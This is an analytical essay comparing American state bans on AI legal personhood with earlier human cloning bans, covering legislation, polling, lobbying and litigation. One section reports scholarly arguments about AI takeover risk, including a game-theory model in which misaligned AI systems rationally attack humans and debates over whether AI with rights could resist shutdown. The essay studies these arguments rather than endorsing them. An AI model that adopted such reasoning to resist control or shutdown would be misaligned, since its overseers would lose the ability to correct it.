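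One possible explanation is pressure from Washington. While the Oklahoma House was voting, the Trump administration was arguing that AI regulation should be left to the federal government. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?*, two attempts in Congress to override state AI laws had already failed, and the administration was promoting a federal framework that would override them. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, complained of "fifty different directions" and 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures that year.

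The evidence for this explanation is thin, however. The administration's stated targets were laws such as Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which put duties on companies that build or use AI. A personhood ban places no burden on those companies at present, and it suits any company that wants to keep owning its models. Tennessee's legislature, which is also Republican, finished its law in April 2026 under the same federal pressure. Even without such pressure, bills die in second chambers every year because nobody who controls the agenda cares enough about them. Legislators can easily vote for a personhood ban, but they can also easily postpone it because no court has granted personhood to an AI.

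**Ohio's** HB 469 had a well-placed sponsor in Representative Thad Claggett, who chairs the House Technology and Innovation Committee (Pluribus News, *States want to clarify*). It also got more publicity than any of the other bills, including a mention in a monologue by the television comedian Stephen Colbert, but it has not passed. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported on 9 November that the state had no substantial AI rules and would probably not pass any before the December deadline, although members of both parties were trying. HB 469 could still pass in the last weeks of the session, as neglected bills sometimes do, but this is unlikely.

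Kentucky could take up AI personhood in 2027. Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat from Lexington, has announced a bill to confirm that AI cannot be considered a person or serve as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Its aim is to ensure that nobody escapes responsibility for a crime just because they used AI to commit it (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). A legislator could support that aim without having an opinion on machine consciousness.

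In all, four states have acted in the four years and eight months since Idaho's law, slightly less than one a year. Cloning bans spread at about the same pace at first. Five states had one four years and eight months after California's ban of October 1997.

### Should the laws have an expiry date?

None of the laws or bills that Rost examined contains a sunset clause or a procedure for scientific review, and he thinks they should because the science is uncertain. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median answer put the odds of machines having "inner experience" within a decade at between 25 and 30 percent. Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, so a statute declaring AI non-sentient may well be correct today. But he objects that the statute would read the same if it were wrong, and nothing in it would prompt anyone to check.

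Rost also fears that institutions would treat these laws as broader than they are. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from spending money to "advocate or promote gun control". Research on gun violence remained legal, but funding for it fell by 96 percent and stayed low for 24 years. Rost concedes that the AI bills do not affect research funding, which weakens the comparison considerably. Officials at the agency risked losing their budget, whereas Utah's law would not take funding from a regulator for asking whether a machine can suffer.

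Rost suggests three remedies. Oklahoma could have included a ten-year sunset clause, a device Congress uses for surveillance powers. A law could require legislators to review it if a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has materially changed. He also praises Britain for setting up a standing committee to advise Parliament on animal sentience as knowledge develops.

Supporters of the bans can answer that letting a ban lapse too early would be worse than keeping it too long. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for frontier AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They doubt that current neural networks are conscious, given the networks' architecture. They argue that even a conscious system might have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms rather than as individuals.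 They also discuss how people could lose control of AI systems that could own property and make contracts as companies do. If they are right, keeping a ban too long would do limited damage, but the harm from letting it lapse at the wrong moment could be very hard to undo. By the mid-2030s, the companies that stand to gain from AI personhood would be richer and better organised, and under a sunset clause they would only need to delay a vote for the ban to lapse. Any later legislature could still repeal a permanent ban by an ordinary majority.

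The history of human cloning bans supports part of that answer. Rhode Island let its ban lapse twice, apparently through inattention. California's advisory committee advised against giving the state's ban an expiry date, so that inaction would leave it in place.

Still, if an AI personhood ban lapsed, AI systems would still have no rights, as in the other states, unless a judge became the first to grant them some. Alexander and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little support among judges for extending legal personality to new kinds of entity. So an accidental lapse would probably do little harm while judges remain reluctant, and the supporters' argument is strongest if that reluctance fades.

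A law with a required review but no expiry date would meet most of both sides' concerns. Australia's 2002 cloning law worked this way. The review it required led to looser rules on research, while the ban on cloned children stayed in force. Rost's idea of a review triggered by a scientific report is similar. However, no legislature can force a later one to take a review seriously.

The case for a review is also much stronger for clauses that declare AI systems non-sentient than for clauses that refuse them legal personhood. The declaration is a factual claim that can turn out to be false, whereas refusing personhood is a choice about a state's own law, which new evidence about consciousness might or might not be a reason to change. Rost treats the two kinds of clause together. Legislators who only wanted to keep companies liable for their products could leave out the declaration, as Tennessee's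 did, and lose nothing.

Alexander and Caviola propose narrower laws. A state that objects to people marrying chatbots could ban such marriages and refuse to recognise those from elsewhere. One that fears machines gaining power could bar AI systems from voting, holding bank accounts or trading shares. Narrow bans would let legislators later try a limited form of liability for AI agents, which Utah's definition of legal personhood rules out. But they would be clumsier, since each new worry would need another bill.

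### Congress and other countries

Congress does not appear to have voted on an AI personhood ban, and the published counts include only state bills. Its members have instead argued about whether states should make their own AI laws at all. A broad federal override might reach a statute like Idaho's, depending on how Congress defined a law "regulating" AI. Idaho's and Utah's laws would have a fair chance of surviving because they regulate courts and officials, not the technology. Alexander and Caviola want a federal committee to study AI personhood before anyone legislates further.

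No national parliament is known to have passed a ban either. By contrast, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in October 2017 that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot. It has never released any document confirming this, and Liebman thinks the announcement was probably a publicity stunt. Critics pointed out that Saudi women and migrant workers lacked rights that the robot had supposedly received.

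On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. They could become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating people for damage they caused. The purpose was to let injured people sue the robot itself and recover money from funds available to pay its claims. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission never proposed such a status.

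The Parliament changed its mind in October 2020, when it adopted another resolution, on liability for AI. It stated that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Alexander and colleagues find that later reports, directives and declarations have moved in the same direction and warn against treating AI as if it were human. For example, the United Nations' advisory body on AI listed "fake friends" among the risks.

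European institutions considered AI personhood in public and rejected it, but they left the law as it was rather than ban it. American state legislators are less confident that doing nothing will be enough. They have some reason for this, because judges in common law systems can develop the law case by case, and animal advocates have spent years asking American courts to recognise an elephant or a chimpanzee as a person. The courts have refused every time so far, but the sponsor of Utah's bill had the elephant case in mind when he introduced it.

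## Who pushes for these bans, and who resists them?

Religious belief, fear of harm and public dislike motivated both the cloning bans and the AI personhood bans. The main difference is that patients' groups and biotechnology companies defended research cloning because they hoped to gain from it, while AI personhood has no comparable defenders. *Denying Personhood to AI* (Smith, Caviola and Alexander, 2026), the first full study of the state bills, found almost no organised opposition and little input from experts on AI or consciousness.

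### Religious belief

In a Time/CNN poll of 1,005 American adults taken within four days of the news about Dolly, 74 percent said cloning human beings was against God's will and 19 percent said it was not. The Catholic Church opposed all human cloning, and evangelical groups campaigned for a total ban.

Religious believers were united against cloning children but disagreed about cloning embryos for research. In 2002 the main Orthodox Jewish organisations in the United States supported research cloning, partly because Jewish law gives an embryo outside the womb a lower status than a fetus. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Mormon who opposed abortion, backed a narrow ban the same year.

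Sponsors of AI bans also cite religion. Thad Claggett, who introduced Ohio's bill, invokes the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God. In AI Frontiers, Alexander and Caviola quote him as saying that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human" and that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient". Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, emailed her reasons to the law professor Sital Kalantry, who published them in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Nichols wrote that natural rights are rooted in "human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms".

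Pope Leo XIV has made a narrower point. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* denies that AI systems "bear responsibility for consequences" and places accountability on the people who design and deploy them, according to *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026). People without religious beliefs could also accept this position.

The image-of-God argument doesn't easily account for corporations, which aren't made in anyone's image but which Idaho and Utah both deliberately kept as legal persons. Christian lawyers faced this problem long ago. Hoel and Aguirre note that Pope Innocent IV's commentary of about 1250 is traditionally credited with the *persona ficta*, or fictional person, which explained how a monastery could hold rights. Innocent stressed that a monastery had no soul, so its rights differed in kind from a human being's. On that reasoning, a believer can deny that an AI system has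 a soul and still let it own a bank account. The image-of-God argument is therefore a much better reason to refuse AI systems human rights than to refuse them a company's rights.

### Fear of harm

The strongest argument against cloning a child was medical, and people could accept it whatever their religion or their view of what an embryo was. In March 2001 Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that cloned Dolly, published an article in *Science* titled *Don't Clone Humans!* They wrote that most cloned animals died before birth or soon after, many with heart or lung defects, and that no test could identify the healthy embryos in advance.

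Other critics worried about what a cloned child's life would be like, rather than about its health. The philosopher Leon Kass, who later chaired President Bush's bioethics council, argued in 1997 that the child would grow up in the shadow of the person it was copied from, and that cloning would turn having children into manufacturing them. This argument would still apply if cloning were safe, but it persuaded fewer people who were not already opposed.

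The people who first pushed to ban AI personhood were worried about land. According to the Associated Press' *Bill would bar Idaho’s lands and animals from ‘personhood’* (2022), Nichols told a committee that some organisations wanted personhood for nonhuman things to limit access to natural resources. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market pressure group, defended her bill as protecting property rights, including the right to own and control "animals, natural resources and technology". Nobody could own a river or a machine in the ordinary way if it were legally a person.

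Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traced North Dakota's law to a different worry, that digital systems would replace human government. It discussed the law alongside a Rhode Island bill against "inhaled" internet hubs that would give AI control over people's bodies. The North Dakota sponsor, Representative Cole Christensen, was more measured in an interview for Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023), saying AI had expanded in the past year in ways "nobody could have anticipated". ChatGPT's release eight months earlier supports his claim.

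More recent sponsors make two arguments, one about liability and one about child safety. The first is that a company could blame its AI system for harm and pay nothing. The second is that chatbots harm young people who become attached to them, and that denying chatbots legal status will help. Smith and colleagues find the second argument especially weak, and they seem right. Denying a chatbot legal status doesn't stop a lonely fourteen-year-old from confiding in it. A rule on who may use companion chatbots, or what they may say to minors, would address the danger directly.

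The AI bans therefore stem from a much wider range of fears than the cloning bans, which stemmed from a medical one. This has helped the bills so far, because legislators who agree on little else can vote for them. It also means that no single discovery would remove the reason for the laws, whereas a safe cloning technique would have removed the medical case against cloning.

### What the polls asked

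Most Americans disliked the idea of human cloning from the start, and their views changed little. When Gallup asked in May 2001 whether cloning humans was "morally acceptable or morally wrong", 88 percent said it was wrong, and 81 percent still said so in 2015. Few of Gallup's moral questions get such lopsided answers.

Opinion on research cloning, by contrast, depended on how the pollster described it, so each side in Congress could cite a majority. In one Gallup poll in May 2002, most people opposed cloning embryos for medical research and most favoured cloning organs for transplants, although scientists hoped to get transplant tissue from cloned embryos.

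Polls about AI show a similar sensitivity. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) cites the AIMS survey, which used nationally representative samples of American adults. The Sentience Institute, which studies and promotes moral concern for new groups of beings, runs the survey, and the figures below are from 2023. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll of registered voters by Noble Predictive Insights for the news service The Center Square.

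| Poll | Question or statement, paraphrased | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time/CNN, February 1997 | Would you clone yourself if you had the chance? | 7% | 91% |
| Gallup, May 2001 | Is cloning humans morally acceptable? | 7% | 88% |
| Gallup, May 2002 | Cloning meant to result in the birth of a human being | 8% | 90% |
| Gallup, May 2002 | Cloning human embryos for medical research | 34% | 61% |
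| Gallup, May 2002 | Cloning human organs for transplants | 59% | 37% |
| AIMS, 2023 | Legal rights for sentient AI | 38% | – |
| AIMS, 2023 | A ban on developing sentient AI | 69% | – |
| Noble, June 2026 | Advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood | 11% | 77% |

In the Noble poll, the 77 percent chose the statement that AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans.

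The AIMS and Noble surveys asked different questions, so the fall from 38 percent in 2023 to 11 percent in 2026 doesn't show that people changed their minds. AIMS respondents had to assume that the AI was sentient. Noble respondents did not, and they had to choose between "legal rights or personhood" and human control, which almost everyone wants. A person could consistently support rights for a machine that feels pain, doubt that any machine will feel pain, and choose "tool" in 2026.

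The AIMS survey also found that one in five adults thought some AI systems were already sentient, a larger share than ever wanted to clone themselves. But the 69 percent who supported a ban on sentient AI must include some people who would give it rights, so people can sympathize with such a machine and still not want anyone to build it.

A legislator reading these numbers would conclude that voting for an AI personhood ban is politically safe, as voting against cloned babies was. The numbers are poorer evidence of what voters would think of a broader bill, such as one that also covered animal-style welfare protections or companies run by software. Judging by research cloning, poll answers on such a bill would vary considerably with the wording of the question.

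### Scientists and AI researchers

Scientists mostly wanted a ban on cloned children. In September 1997 the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology endorsed a voluntary five-year moratorium on cloning human beings, and in 2002 a National Academies panel recommended a legal ban. These bodies had a stake in the outcome, since a cloned baby with severe defects would have led to restrictions on the whole field. Their support also made the narrow ban respectable, because legislators could cite Nobel laureates while protecting stem cell research.

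AI researchers offer legislators no such agreement. In Dreksler and colleagues' 2024 survey, which Rost used to argue for expiry dates, the median estimate of the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 was 25 percent among researchers and 30 percent among 838 members of the American public. Caviola and Saad asked 67 specialists in AI, philosophy and forecasting similar questions. Rost reports that their median estimates were a 20 percent chance that someone will create a digital mind by 2030 and a 90 percent chance that such minds are possible at all. These 67 may not be typical, because people who agree to answer a survey about digital minds probably take the idea more seriously than their colleagues do.

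Theories of consciousness do not settle the matter either. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a mind is conscious when its specialised parts share information through a common workspace. In 2023 a large team of scientists and philosophers applied this theory and five others to existing AI systems and found no strong candidate for consciousness. In 2024 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini concluded that some language-based agents might already meet the conditions of global workspace theory.

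Some researchers reject the whole discussion of AI welfare. *AI Welfare Is Bullshit* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for a leading machine learning conference, uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without concern for whether it is true.

This disagreement matters mainly for the clauses that declare AI non-sentient. No cloning ban required a legislature to rule on an open scientific question like whether AI is sentient, although arguments about when an embryo becomes a person came close.

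### Who had something to lose

Research cloning had powerful supporters. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, the industry's main lobby, opposed cloning children but fought the total ban. The Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research united patients' groups, universities and scientific societies. The actor Christopher Reeve, paralysed in a riding accident, asked senators in 2002 not to outlaw the research. That year CuresNow, a Hollywood-backed campaign, brought back Harry and Louise, the fictional couple whose television advertisements had helped defeat President Clinton's health plan, and showed them worrying about the total ban.

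These groups were effective because they could name a person with a disease and describe the treatment that the bill threatened. Their opponents also drew support from outside the anti-abortion movement. Judy Norsigian, a feminist health campaigner, favoured a moratorium on research cloning because laboratories would need large numbers of women's eggs, which are risky to collect.

Reproductive cloning had hardly any defenders. The veteran gay rights activist Randolfe Wicker founded the Clone Rights United Front in New York soon after the news about Dolly, and the Raelians had their company Clonaid, but neither group could win legislators' votes.

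AI personhood's open supporters resemble Wicker more than the biotechnology industry. Brakel lists the Sentience Institute, the AI Rights Institute and the United Foundation for AI Rights, which has compared personhood bans to laws that denied women the vote. People have also become attached to particular models. Users campaigned in early 2026 to save OpenAI's GPT-4o from replacement, and more than a hundred people attended a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. This attachment could become a political force, but nobody can yet point to a patient whom a personhood ban would leave untreated.

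AI companies disagree about whether their products might matter morally. In the published constitution it uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic writes, "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count in their own right. It calls the issue "live enough to warrant caution". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is certain that AI systems are not moral patients. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he describes them as "internally hollow" and quotes Anthropic's constitution as an example of what developers should not do.

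Neither position amounts to a demand for legal personhood. The companies' silence in state legislatures is not surprising, because a ban does them no harm today and a model with property rights could in principle refuse to work.

Supporters of the bans are better organised than their opponents. Smith and colleagues document cooperation between people in different states, beyond shared wording that anyone could have copied from a public website. The Idaho Freedom Foundation backed the first law. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group focused on family policy, has published its own case against AI personhood. The Future of Life Institute, which was founded to prevent human extinction and campaigns against extreme risks from AI, employs Brakel, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, co-wrote *The Rights Monster*. The two institutes are unusual allies, but they can support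 the same statute without agreeing about souls.

### The case for refusing AI personhood

Hoel and Aguirre make the most developed argument, and they make it separately for natural persons (such as human beings) and juristic persons (such as companies).

Hoel and Aguirre hold that natural personhood requires a single stream of conscious experience that lasts over time and can feel good or bad. The person who suffers today is the same person who dreads suffering tomorrow, and human rights protect that continuing subject. A frontier AI system may run as thousands of simultaneous copies that start and stop with each task. Even if each copy had brief experiences, there might be no lasting subject to hold the rights. The argument could stop applying if engineers built a different kind of machine, because it does not depend on silicon being unable to think.

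Their argument against juristic personhood is about power. A company needs people to act for it, but an AI system could use a company's rights by itself. It could also argue for more rights, fluently and to millions of people at once, which no company can do. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, adds that AI systems can be copied, so if they could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters. Companies can already spend money to influence elections, and an AI system in charge of one would gain that power immediately.

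Giving AI systems some legal rights may be less likely to lead to further rights than this suggests. Companies have had legal personality for centuries and still cannot vote. Legislatures have given ships, churches and cities some rights and not others. And as Alexander and Caviola point out in AI Frontiers, a sufficiently powerful AI system might accumulate wealth and influence without any legal status. Hoel and Aguirre would answer that AI systems, unlike ships, could lobby. The disagreement is over whether legislators could keep refusing further rights to a persuasive and useful machine, and there is no evidence on that yet.

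A more practical objection is that if an AI system were a person, people injured by its mistakes might have to sue the system instead of the company that built it. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that an AI system has no assets of its own. A law could require the developer to give it money or insurance, but the developer would want to provide as little as possible, and nobody knows how much harm to plan for. Courts can "pierce the veil" and make a company's owners pay its debts, but they seldom do. Brakel describes how a firm might exploit this by setting up an AI entity to take risks the firm would rather avoid, then letting it fail when things went wrong.

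Suleyman worries instead about control. He argues that people will struggle to control systems more capable than themselves, and that a system trained to think it may be conscious and have rights may be impossible to control. This is a serious argument about how to train models, but it gives less support to state personhood bans, because a company could fully comply with Utah's law and keep telling its model that its moral status is uncertain.

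### The case for keeping it possible

Some people who want to leave room for AI rights worry about the same danger. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) assume that companies will build AI systems with human-level abilities and with goals that people do not share. They then ask what such a system would rationally do under current law.

Salib and Goldstein think current law puts humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, because people may switch off or retrain a system whenever they like, and the system can keep nothing it earns by behaving well. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the other side gets 0. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0, so both attack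 and get 1 instead of 3.

They propose giving such systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, which companies already have. Humans and AI systems could then trade repeatedly. If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 5, an AI system that expected humans to keep the peace would do better by keeping it too, because breaking it would be worth only 4. They think a right not to be mistreated would not have this effect, because it gives the system nothing to trade. Their proposal does not depend on AI being conscious.

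One weakness of the proposal is that, with the same numbers, a side that expects an attack should still strike first, since 1 is more than 0. The rights therefore help only if each side trusts the other to respect them. The proposal also assumes that AI systems will keep wanting something that humans can supply. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Salib and his interviewer discussed that problem and whether any company could profit from building an AI system that keeps its own earnings. If none could, the rights might exist in law with no AI system to use them.

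Opponents also fear that an AI system with rights could not legally be turned off. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, list Suleyman, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark among the prominent people who share this fear. Alexander and Simon reply that the state can dissolve a company, so an AI system with only a company's legal status would pose no special problem. A system with something like human rights would be a harder case, but the law already lets governments quarantine the sick and hold suspects before trial. They argue that suspending a system while storing its data would fit those precedents because it is reversible, whereas deleting it would be closer to execution.

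This works in theory, but it relies on courts and agencies acting in time against something that may think much faster than they do. Alexander and Simon concede that the plan would need people to pay for it and AI systems to accept it. They do not want rights for today's models or recommend building models that would deserve rights.

Alexander and Caviola accept that current language models probably should not be persons, but they object that a broad ban rules out every later arrangement before anyone has studied one. For instance, a court might bar an AI agent that breaks the law from using computing power, which could deter the agent even if it feels no fear. Supporters of a ban can reasonably respond that a later legislature could repeal it, so how much a ban limits later options depends on how hard repeal would be.

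### What could split the supporters of AI bans?

Research cloning divided opponents of cloning for three reasons. It began with the same laboratory steps as reproductive cloning, a strong lobby wanted it, and many people thought a ban on reproductive cloning alone was worse than no ban. A dispute over AI personhood would need something like all three conditions to deadlock the bills.

**Embryo personhood** is the most politically contentious issue. The law professor Michael Froomkin told Straight Arrow News that the word "person" is "less well defined than you might think". Utah's sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, told Kalantry that "pre-birth entities are persons". Kalantry argues that legislators in Idaho and Utah use human genes as the test of personhood, which includes embryos and excludes AI but doesn't explain why companies count as persons. If a sponsor wrote that test into an AI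 bill, the bill would also be about abortion, and Democrats who had voted happily against robot rights would stop supporting it.

However, legislators can easily avoid this split by stating what is not a person without defining when a human being becomes one, as Tennessee's legislature eventually did. Drafters of cloning bills could not avoid it this way, because the procedure involved an embryo.

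Oklahoma's Republican sponsor and Kentucky's Democratic one both want to stop people avoiding liability by blaming their software. But companies can contest liability without claiming that AI is a person. When the mother of a boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, the company argued that its chatbot's output was speech its users had a constitutional right to receive, and that it sold a service, not a product (Schneier, 2026, *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*). A personhood ban would not have prevented either defence, though a federal judge accepted neither in May 2025. OpenAI has also pleaded free speech in a similar case.

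A legislature serious about liability would have to regulate those defences, as California did when it stopped defendants from claiming that their AI acted autonomously. The industry would then have something to lose, and legislators who dislike regulation would have a reason to vote no. But their opposition would probably lead to a weaker bill, not a deadlock. Sponsors can drop the liability clause and pass the rest, since supporters of tough liability rules have little reason to prefer no law to a bare personhood ban.

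Corporate personhood already divides the people who write about AI rights. The socialist magazine Jacobin, in *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026), opposes AI personhood because it considers corporate personhood a fiction that the rich have used to gain privileges and escape accountability. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, argues from the created nature of human beings and also worries that lawyers will use corporate rights, among other precedents, to extend existing rights to AI by analogy. But Republican sponsors in Idaho and Utah took care to protect companies. North Dakota's first draft suggests that a bill attacking corporate rights in general would immediately lose their support.

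A dispute is more likely over companies with no humans in charge. President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026, though he acknowledged "real risks". Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of limited liability company run solely by an AI agent. The enacted bans leave open whether such a company is allowed, while Ohio's bill would forbid it.

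AI-run companies are the closest match to research cloning, because they might make money but share a legal form with the AI personhood that alarms people. A bill can ban AI personhood without mentioning AI-run companies, or it can ban both. Business-minded legislators might accept only a bill that doesn't mention the companies. Hoel and Aguirre would think such a bill left open the shortcut they fear most, and some of their allies might conclude that it tacitly approved AI-run companies.

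No lobby has yet formed against bans on AI personhood. An entrepreneur who wants software to run a company can usually name a human on the paperwork and let the software make the decisions, so few people have needed to fight for the right to leave the human out. This could change if Delaware, which earns much of its public revenue from registering companies, decided to offer that right.

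## Who enforces these bans, and what do they miss?

Prosecutors are supposed to enforce bans on cloning a child, but nobody is known to have cloned one, and no prosecution has become well known. Judges and officials, rather than police and prosecutors, apply AI personhood bans, and only when somebody asks them to treat an AI system as a person. A lawsuit against Utah's ban ended in May 2025 without a ruling on whether the legislature had the power to pass it. The widest gap in these bans is that they don't stop an AI system from running a company, which is already a legal person.

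### The people who claimed to be cloning children

On 27 December 2002 Brigitte Boisselier, the chemist who ran Clonaid, told reporters in Florida that a cloned girl called Eve had been born. She promised DNA tests, which would have settled the matter quickly because a clone has the same nuclear genes as the person she was copied from. The tests never took place, and the journalist who had agreed to arrange them soon warned that the announcement might be a hoax.

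Florida had no cloning ban, so Bernard Siegel, a lawyer there, tried child protection law. Within days he asked a county court to appoint a guardian for Eve, arguing that a cloned baby might be seriously ill and that Clonaid was exploiting her. The judge summoned the company's officers. Boisselier testified that the child was in Israel, and in late January 2003 the judge dismissed the petition because a Florida court had no jurisdiction over her. Siegel had made Clonaid answer questions in court, which no one else had done, but he could not find out whether the child existed.

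In January 2001, Severino Antinori, the Italian doctor whom British peers named in their debate that year, announced a cloning project with Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist in Kentucky. They later fell out. Antinori spoke of cloned pregnancies in 2002 but never produced a cloned baby. Zavos said in 2004 that he had placed a cloned embryo in a woman, and then that she had not become pregnant. In 2009 he told a British newspaper that he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women, also without success. He said his patients came from Britain, the United States and the Middle East, and he kept the laboratory's location secret.

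No independent scientist confirmed any of this. If Zavos was telling the truth, he had done what the British and Californian bans forbid, but apparently outside both places. A national or state ban on implanting cloned embryos does little to stop a doctor who is willing to travel.

### The Food and Drug Administration's claim

The United States had no federal ban, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in 1998 that it didn't need one to stop human cloning. In a letter, it wrote that anyone who wanted to clone a human being had to apply for its permission, and that it would refuse because of "major unresolved safety questions". As The New Atlantis points out, the agency sent the letter only to institutional review boards, the committees that vet research on people at universities and hospitals. The letter was therefore likely to miss people like Richard Seed, who had no such institution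 behind him.

The New Atlantis also reports that the letter led to no follow-up action. But three years later, in 2001, the agency's investigators visited a laboratory that Clonaid had set up in West Virginia, and Boisselier agreed not to attempt human cloning in the United States while the law was unclear. The agency's doubtful claim of authority therefore had some effect, though Clonaid may never have been able to clone anyone.

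The FDA's claim of authority over human cloning was also limited by the agency's role, which is to judge whether treatments are safe and effective. It cited safety as its reason for refusing to allow cloning. If scientists had made cloning safe, the agency would have lost that reason, and people who object to cloning on moral grounds would have found its authority a poor substitute for a statute.

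### Why the lack of prosecutions proves so little

There are no known cloned children, perhaps because the bans deterred people, the procedure was too difficult, or hardly anyone wanted it. The record is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

As long as doctors cannot clone people, the absence of cloned children does not show whether a ban deters anyone. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 people would pay for a cloned child if the law allowed it. If cloning worked reliably and a ban deterred 90 of them, ten children would be born, and investigators would have ten cases. If cloning did not work at all, no children would be born whether the ban deterred 90 people or nobody.

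Comparing places with and without bans doesn't show whether bans work, because the number of cloned babies appears to be zero in both. Demand was small but probably not zero, since only 7 percent of Americans told pollsters in 1997 that they would clone themselves, and Seed claimed to have four couples. Clonaid's promise to stop work in the United States and Zavos's secrecy about his laboratory are slight evidence of deterrence. But both had reason to seem close to success, and they could have used legal obstacles as an excuse for not having produced a cloned baby.

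Prosecutors have used related laws against scientists working on cloning and gene editing. Hwang Woo-suk falsely claimed to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos, and in 2009 a South Korean court convicted him of embezzling research money and illegally buying human eggs. Chinese prosecutors used a law on medical practice against He Jiankui, who had edited the genes of babies. Both cases concerned events that had already happened, such as payments and births. A ban on implanting a cloned embryo could be enforced in the same way, but only after somebody had implanted one.

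### How a judge would apply an AI personhood ban

An AI personhood ban applies when someone asks for an AI system to be recognised as a person. Suppose a developer sues a customer in Utah in the name of an AI agent, claiming that the customer owes the agent money. The customer's lawyer asks the judge to dismiss the case because Utah law forbids courts to recognise an AI system as a person. If the judge agrees, the developer has to sue in his own name or his company's. The customer can appeal if the judge refuses. None of this involves an investigation or a fine.

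According to Liebman, Idaho put its law in the part of its code on civil lawsuits, in a chapter called "Parties to Actions". A lawyer would look there to find out who can sue. The ban in the Utah Code also applies outside the courts, so a licensing board, for example, could not give an AI system a professional licence in its own right.

Private people can still treat an AI as a person. A company in Utah can call its software the chief executive, and a man can hold a wedding with his chatbot. The law matters only if one of them wants a court or an official to recognize the arrangement.

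For now, judges reach the same result as AI personhood bans by interpreting older, unrelated laws. In January 2025 Colorado's highest court decided 6–0 that five elephants at a zoo could not challenge their confinement, because "an elephant is not a person" under Colorado law, according to the ABA Journal's *Animal Law* page. Liebman cites a 2025 federal appeals court ruling that an AI system cannot be an author under the Copyright Act.

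A ban would make a difference if a judge were otherwise inclined to grant personhood. Hawaii's Supreme Court scheduled a hearing for 9 November 2026 in a case about two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project, the animal rights group that brought the case, this is only the third time a state's highest court has agreed to hear such a claim. The Hawaii justices can consider whether the common law should protect an elephant, while a Utah judge would have to start with a statute that forbids that conclusion.

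Courts that reject animal personhood often add that legislatures should decide the matter, and the legislatures of Idaho and Utah now have. Liebman thinks judges should be less deferential because the sponsors got basic facts wrong, but a judge who objected to a sponsor's statements would still have to apply the law as enacted.

### The lawsuit against Utah

The Nonhuman Rights Project and a local lawyer, Joel Ban, sued Utah on 29 January 2025. The group's New York case for Happy the elephant had helped prompt Utah's law. The lawsuit asked the court to declare that the legislature had violated the state constitution by ruling out legal personhood for animals. It did not ask the court to make any animal a person.

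The main claim was about the separation of powers. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* argues that Utah's judges have always been able to create and abolish rights under the common law. Among its examples is a decision by Utah's Supreme Court to abolish an old right to sue a spouse's lover. On this view, a law that tells judges never to find a right in anything nonhuman is a "legislative attempt to mandate legal conclusions". The complaint made three further claims:

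- The law took away legal remedies, because Utah lets people leave money in trust for a pet. The group argued that a pet with a right to trust money is already a legal person, so a ban on recognising animals as persons would make the trust unenforceable.
- It tried to tie the hands of every future legislature.
- It took over the courts' function of interpreting the law.

The state asked the court to dismiss the case in March, and the group replied in April. Much of the argument was about standing, meaning whether the plaintiffs had the right to bring the dispute to court. The table draws on the Office of the Utah Attorney General's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* and the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum Opposing Motion Authorized by Rule 12(b)* (2025).

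| Issue | Utah's argument | The plaintiffs' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | The law has not harmed the plaintiffs, and someone with a pet trust would have a more direct interest | Utah's courts let any "appropriate party" raise a question of great public importance, even if another party is better placed |
| A new statute ending that kind of standing from 7 May 2025 | The court should take it into account | It cannot apply to a lawsuit filed in January |
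| Public importance | There is "no public clamor" for giving animals human rights | The law's own sponsor called the issue "really quite a big issue" |
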